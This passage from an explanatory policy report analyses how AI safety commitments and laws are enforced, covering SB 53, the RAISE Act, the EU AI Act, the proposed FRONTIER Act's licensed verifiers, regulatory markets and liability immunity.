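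Companies did better at keeping the Seoul promise to publish a framework. Twelve had one by the end of 2025, though some were late. xAI published a draft in February 2025 and said a final version would follow within three months, but released it in August. Because xAI had given a date, everyone could see that the final version was late.

AI companies have a mixed record of keeping promises about particular models. As its framework required, Anthropic switched on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the framework's weapons threshold. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said the report was delayed because the early release had been experimental,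 so whether a company has kept such a commitment can depend on what counts as a release.

The promises that demanded the most of companies have fared worst. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the control of future AI. It disbanded the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received close to that share. Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training when keeping it looked likely to make the company fall behind its competitors.

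These cases are too few to show how often companies keep such promises, and nobody knows what the companies would have done without them. Still, companies have mostly kept promises to publish a document or add a filter, and have weakened or abandoned promises that would have slowed them down. Based on that record, most of the six will probably have an auditor under contract by 31 December or soon after. A harder test will come when an auditor reports a serious fault a week before a planned launch, because the accord lets the company decide whether to delay, and the company would lose money by waiting.

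## What must law add to technical assurance?

A law could require that delay, but legislators would first have to decide how much danger justifies one. A test can show that the chatbot company's filter stops 95 of every 100 requests for weapons help, but whether letting five through is acceptable depends on how much risk the public should bear for a useful product.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Congress has not passed, would treat safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $1 billion. The model would pass if it brought $2 billion a year in benefits, while a less useful model with the same safeguards might fail. Yet most of the benefits could go to the developer and its customers, while anyone could be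 a victim. A fixed ceiling on expected deaths, like the one in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, would treat both models alike, but measurement can't settle which rule is fairer.

### Access, penalties and compensation

Government testers in Britain and the United States still depend largely on developers' voluntary cooperation. A statute can give testers the right to read a developer's records, interview its staff and test its model without filters, and can set penalties for companies that refuse.

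Penalties must be large enough for a company to notice. SB 53, California's law on the most capable AI models, caps the fine for one violation at $1 million, which a company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes. The FRONTIER Act has the same maximum but would count each day of a continuing violation separately, so a violation that lasted a year could bring fines of up to $365 million.

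Fines normally go to the state and do not compensate the victims. If the fraudster behind the false payment letters has disappeared, the law must decide whether the building company's clients bear the loss or can recover it from a bank or the writing assistant's developer.

A statute also binds companies that would rather not take part, such as those that stayed out of the White House accord. But American officials would struggle to enforce a fine against a foreign developer that publishes its weights online and has no office or assets in the United States.

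### Who sets the goal, who checks and who punishes

SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to publish their safety plans, while the EU AI Act requires checks before certain systems go on sale. The FRONTIER Act would add outside auditors and licensed verifiers. Ordinary liability law mostly applies after somebody has suffered harm, when a court decides who pays.

| Design | Who sets the goal | Who checks | Who punishes | Status in December 2026 |
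|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | The company, on topics listed in the law | State officials and the public | State authorities | SB 53 in force; RAISE Act enacted, effective January 2027 |
| Mandatory outside audit | The company, within federal minimum requirements | An auditor the company hires | Federal and state attorneys general | Proposed in the FRONTIER Act |
| Certification before sale | Legislators and standards bodies | The company or an approved outside body | National authorities | EU AI Act in force, but these duties start in December 2027 |
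| Licensed private regulators | Government | Private regulators that compete for clients | The private regulator; government can withdraw its licence | Proposed; the FRONTIER Act contains a version |
| Liability | Legislators and courts | Courts, usually after harm | Courts, by awarding damages | In force under general law |

### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a safety framework and publish their risk assessments when they release a new model. All covered developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days.

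The company still chooses its own thresholds, so the state can punish it for breaking its framework but can do little if the framework is weak. A company may also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company that dropped a promise to stop training, as Anthropic did in February 2026, would have to explain the change but would not need permission.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends this approach as a way to collect evidence before legislating further. Companies have much of the technical expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. Because the law prescribes no particular safeguard, it is unlikely to entrench a bad one.

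Whether this works depends on choices that California is making now. Ziosi and colleagues list three: which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks must be, and how to sort incident reports. A rule that covers companies based on how much computing they use misses one that builds an equally dangerous model with less. Officials can do little with a vague framework. If 100 incident reports arrive in a month, somebody has to recognise the three that need action, and OpenAI failed at this step before the Hugging Face breach.

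The Carnegie report also recommends that California build up its capacity to evaluate models and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Since working on the report, one of its writers has joined the state's emergency services office, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The version the legislature first passed also banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed that ban, so the state no longer sets its own limit on acceptable risk. Illinois has a similar framework.

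### Checks before sale in Europe

The EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a system goes on the market, but only for high-risk AI, which generally includes systems that screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan. The provider must show that the system meets requirements on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security. For most high-risk uses, the provider does the assessment itself. An outside organisation, called a notified body, takes part for some biometric systems and for products, such as many medical devices, that already need outside approval.

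These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards companies need in order to comply were not ready. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Once they apply, they will cover the bank whose lending model drifted but not the fraudster's writing assistant, because drafting business letters is not a high-risk use.

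Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which began on 2 August 2025. They must document their models. If a model poses a systemic risk, its developer must also test it against attack, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

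Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand access to a model to evaluate it and, if necessary, require the developer to withdraw it. Withdrawing an open-weight model would stop further distribution but leave existing copies in use.

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, criticised the Act while it was still a proposal. They found that, apart from banning a few uses, it set out procedures for managing risks without deciding which risks are acceptable. They also objected to leaving the details to private standards bodies, whose technical committees consist mostly of industry employees. They argued that this arrangement is reasonable for screw threads, but one such body has published a standard on bias in AI, a subject that courts normally judge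 case by case.

A US bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would have the government do the testing itself. The most powerful models would have to go through an Energy Department programme before reaching the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the bill in September 2025, and AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) lists it as not enacted. It would remove the conflict of interest that comes from a company paying its own assessor. But a shortage of government testers could delay every release, and those delays would put pressure on the testers to approve models quickly.

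### Licensed verifiers in the US bills

The more developed American proposal uses private verifiers. It first appeared in June 2026 in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. On 23 July they and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the same framework, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, 2026).

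The bill would require every large developer to undergo an annual audit of whether it follows its own framework. Very large developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework is good enough. This verification requirement covers fewer companies than the one in the earlier June draft, which would have applied to any frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

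Under the FRONTIER Act, verification would work as follows:

1. A would-be verifier submits a plan that describes its tests. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security grants a licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that its plan is adequate.
2. The developer hires a licensed verifier and gives it access to records, staff and systems. The verifier must disclose any material limit on that access in its report.
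3. At least every six months, the verifier sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer cannot suppress it.
4. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will correct any faults, and the verifier has another seven to judge whether those steps are adequate.
5. The developer publishes a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Disobeying an order could cost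 $10 million a day for each violation.

The bill would therefore supply much of what the White House accord lacks, including a power to stop a release. But the developer would still choose its verifier, as polluters in Gujarat chose their auditors before the reform. The Under Secretary could order extra assessments to reproduce a verifier's findings, similar to Gujarat's backchecks, but the bill doesn't require these assessments to be random or unannounced.

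In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight will begin too late without truly independent verification and records made as events happen. The Hugging Face breach supports the point about records, because a verifier who arrived months later would have depended on whatever OpenAI had logged.

The verifiers may also lack reliable methods. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that the most important requirements in OpenAI's proposed federal framework, including third-party audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that it is still very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. A licence cannot supply reliable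 methods, but a guaranteed market for verification would give firms a reason to develop better ones.

The bill also covers only catastrophic risks, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. If a fraudster used a chatbot to cheat 20,000 people of $5,000 each, the loss would be $100 million, a tenth of the threshold. SB 53 has similar limits, so most of the misuse that victims report would still fall under other laws.

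The FRONTIER Act would also bar states from imposing their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of such laws. Congress could therefore replace rules already in force with a system that would take more than a year to start working. The June draft would have blocked state laws on model development for three years, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page shows the bill pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

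### Regulatory markets

Licensed verification resembles an idea that Hadfield and Clark set out in 2023. They argue that governments lack the technical skill to regulate AI directly and that companies left to regulate themselves answer to nobody the public elected. (Both had ties to the industry: Clark worked at Anthropic, and Hadfield listed OpenAI among her affiliations.) Their "regulatory market" has five steps:

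1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. Private regulators apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve that outcome.
3. The government requires every company in the field to buy the services of a licensed regulator. Companies can choose among regulators and switch.
4. The private regulator writes rules, monitors its clients and penalises violations. It might, for instance, analyse data from its clients' cars to detect risky driving.
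5. The government measures the results and suspends or withdraws the licences of regulators that fall short.

For writing assistants, the public goal might be a maximum number of confirmed frauds per million letters. One regulator might limit near-identical letters, while another might check new customers' identities. Hadfield and Clark want regulators to compete on cost and efficiency but not on how well they meet the public goal, so both would have a reason to find the cheaper method that works.

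A company could choose the regulator that demands the least of it. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge this risk and cite two warnings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies had no formal government oversight and a legal shield against liability for their mistakes. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the US aviation authority had too little money to supervise the work it had delegated.

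They reply that a regulator caught being lenient can lose its licence, and with it every client. Suppose a regulator earns $40 million a year and could gain a client worth another $2 million by going easy on it. Counting only one year's income, leniency pays if the chance of losing the licence is below about 5 percent. The government has to keep the chance above that level, but it would watch perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies, and rival regulators would have a reason to report cheating.

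The reply works best for frequent harms such as car accidents or fraud, where a government can compare one regulator's clients with another's. A regulator that is lenient about biological weapons might face almost no risk of losing its licence before a disaster. The threat of losing a licence is also weaker when there are few regulators, because the government may have nobody to replace them. Hadfield and Clark say that a competitive market is hard to sustain if only two or three companies develop a given kind of AI. Very few developers would meet the FRONTIER Act's test for verification.

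The bill contains a version of the threat. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. The June draft lacked this exception, so it could have punished a verifier whose recommendation the developer had ignored.

### Should a certificate protect a company from lawsuits?

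The two federal texts would protect the verifier. Under the FRONTIER Act, nobody could sue a licensed verifier over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except for wilful misconduct that led to death or serious injury. A verifier that followed its legal obligations could not be guilty of such misconduct. The developer would get no comparable immunity, and the June draft expressly left existing common-law remedies unchanged. In 2025, an early version of California's bill SB 813 went further by offering certified developers a defence against claims for injury and property damage.

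Supporters of protection can argue that a verifier paid a few million dollars cannot accept responsibility for a $10 billion disaster, and that no insurer would cover that liability. Without immunity, competent firms might refuse the work. Protection would also reward developers for joining a voluntary scheme, which careless companies otherwise have little reason to do. And it would prevent a jury from using hindsight to judge a company that had followed the best available advice.

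However, shielding certified developers from liability can leave victims with nobody to sue. It also weakens developers' reason to do more than the certificate requires. Suppose a certified developer discovers a flaw that will cause $5 million in harm and would cost $1 million to repair. Repairing it saves the developer $4 million if it has to pay for the harm, but if the certificate protects it, the developer saves $1 million by doing nothing. The protection also makes lenient certifiers more attractive, since their certificates are easier to get and give the same protection.

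Immunity for verifiers also restores one of the conditions that Hadfield and Clark blame for the credit-rating failure, though the bill adds the oversight that was missing then. Verifiers have a stronger case for some protection than developers, who control the model and earn most of the money from it. But the bill's exception to immunity is so narrow that a merely careless verifier would risk little beyond losing its licence.

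A law can reward certification without removing the right to compensation. It could treat a certificate as evidence of reasonable care, which a victim could rebut, and withdraw that benefit if the company hid information from the assessor. Or it could replace lawsuits with a fund, as the United States does for many vaccine injuries, paying victims from a tax on each dose. A similar tax on AI developers would compensate victims without a long trial, but would give developers little reason to be careful unless riskier companies paid more.

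The EU has not given certified companies general protection from liability. New EU product liability rules apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treat software, including AI, as a product. An injured person does not have to prove negligence. A court may consider whether the product met safety requirements, but compliance alone does not defeat the claim. The rules cover death, injury and damage to property or data, but not purely financial losses, so they would not help clients who had paid a fraudster.

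### When the law names the test

Suppose that in 2024 a legislature had required every chatbot to refuse 95 percent of a published list of 1,000 dangerous requests. Developers would soon have trained their models on the list. Attackers would have switched to splitting requests across many sessions, and a company could have met the legal standard while its product became easier to misuse. The company would also have had less reason to pay for a better test that the law did not recognise. New York City's hiring law has part of this weakness, because it prescribes a ratio that can look acceptable when many applicants are missing from the data.

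A numerical threshold for coverage can go out of date in the same way. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability each year, then in two years a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take a quarter as many and fall outside the FRONTIER Act. The Under Secretary could raise the bill's threshold by regulation but not lower it, so Congress would have to pass another law to cover the more efficient model.

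Outcome-based duties set a goal and leave the choice of test open. The FRONTIER Act would set the goal of acceptable risk, let each verifier propose its own methods, and withdraw a verifier's licence if technology made those methods obsolete. The Under Secretary would also review the minimum requirements for developers' frameworks every year. This leaves room for better tests, but a company may not know in advance what will satisfy the verifier, and two verifiers may disagree. Officials also cannot observe whether the risk of a rare catastrophe is acceptable, so they still have to judge the methods.

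A legislature could combine the approaches. For fraud, it could set a measurable limit on losses and let companies decide how to meet it. For biological weapons, it could require current expert testing and have an agency update the details, while the statute sets the goal and the penalties.

The June draft took a blunter approach. Its rules on transparency and verification would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider an outdated law, but if they miss the deadline, the good rules lapse along with the bad ones. They could easily miss it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of those bills had yet reached the House floor.
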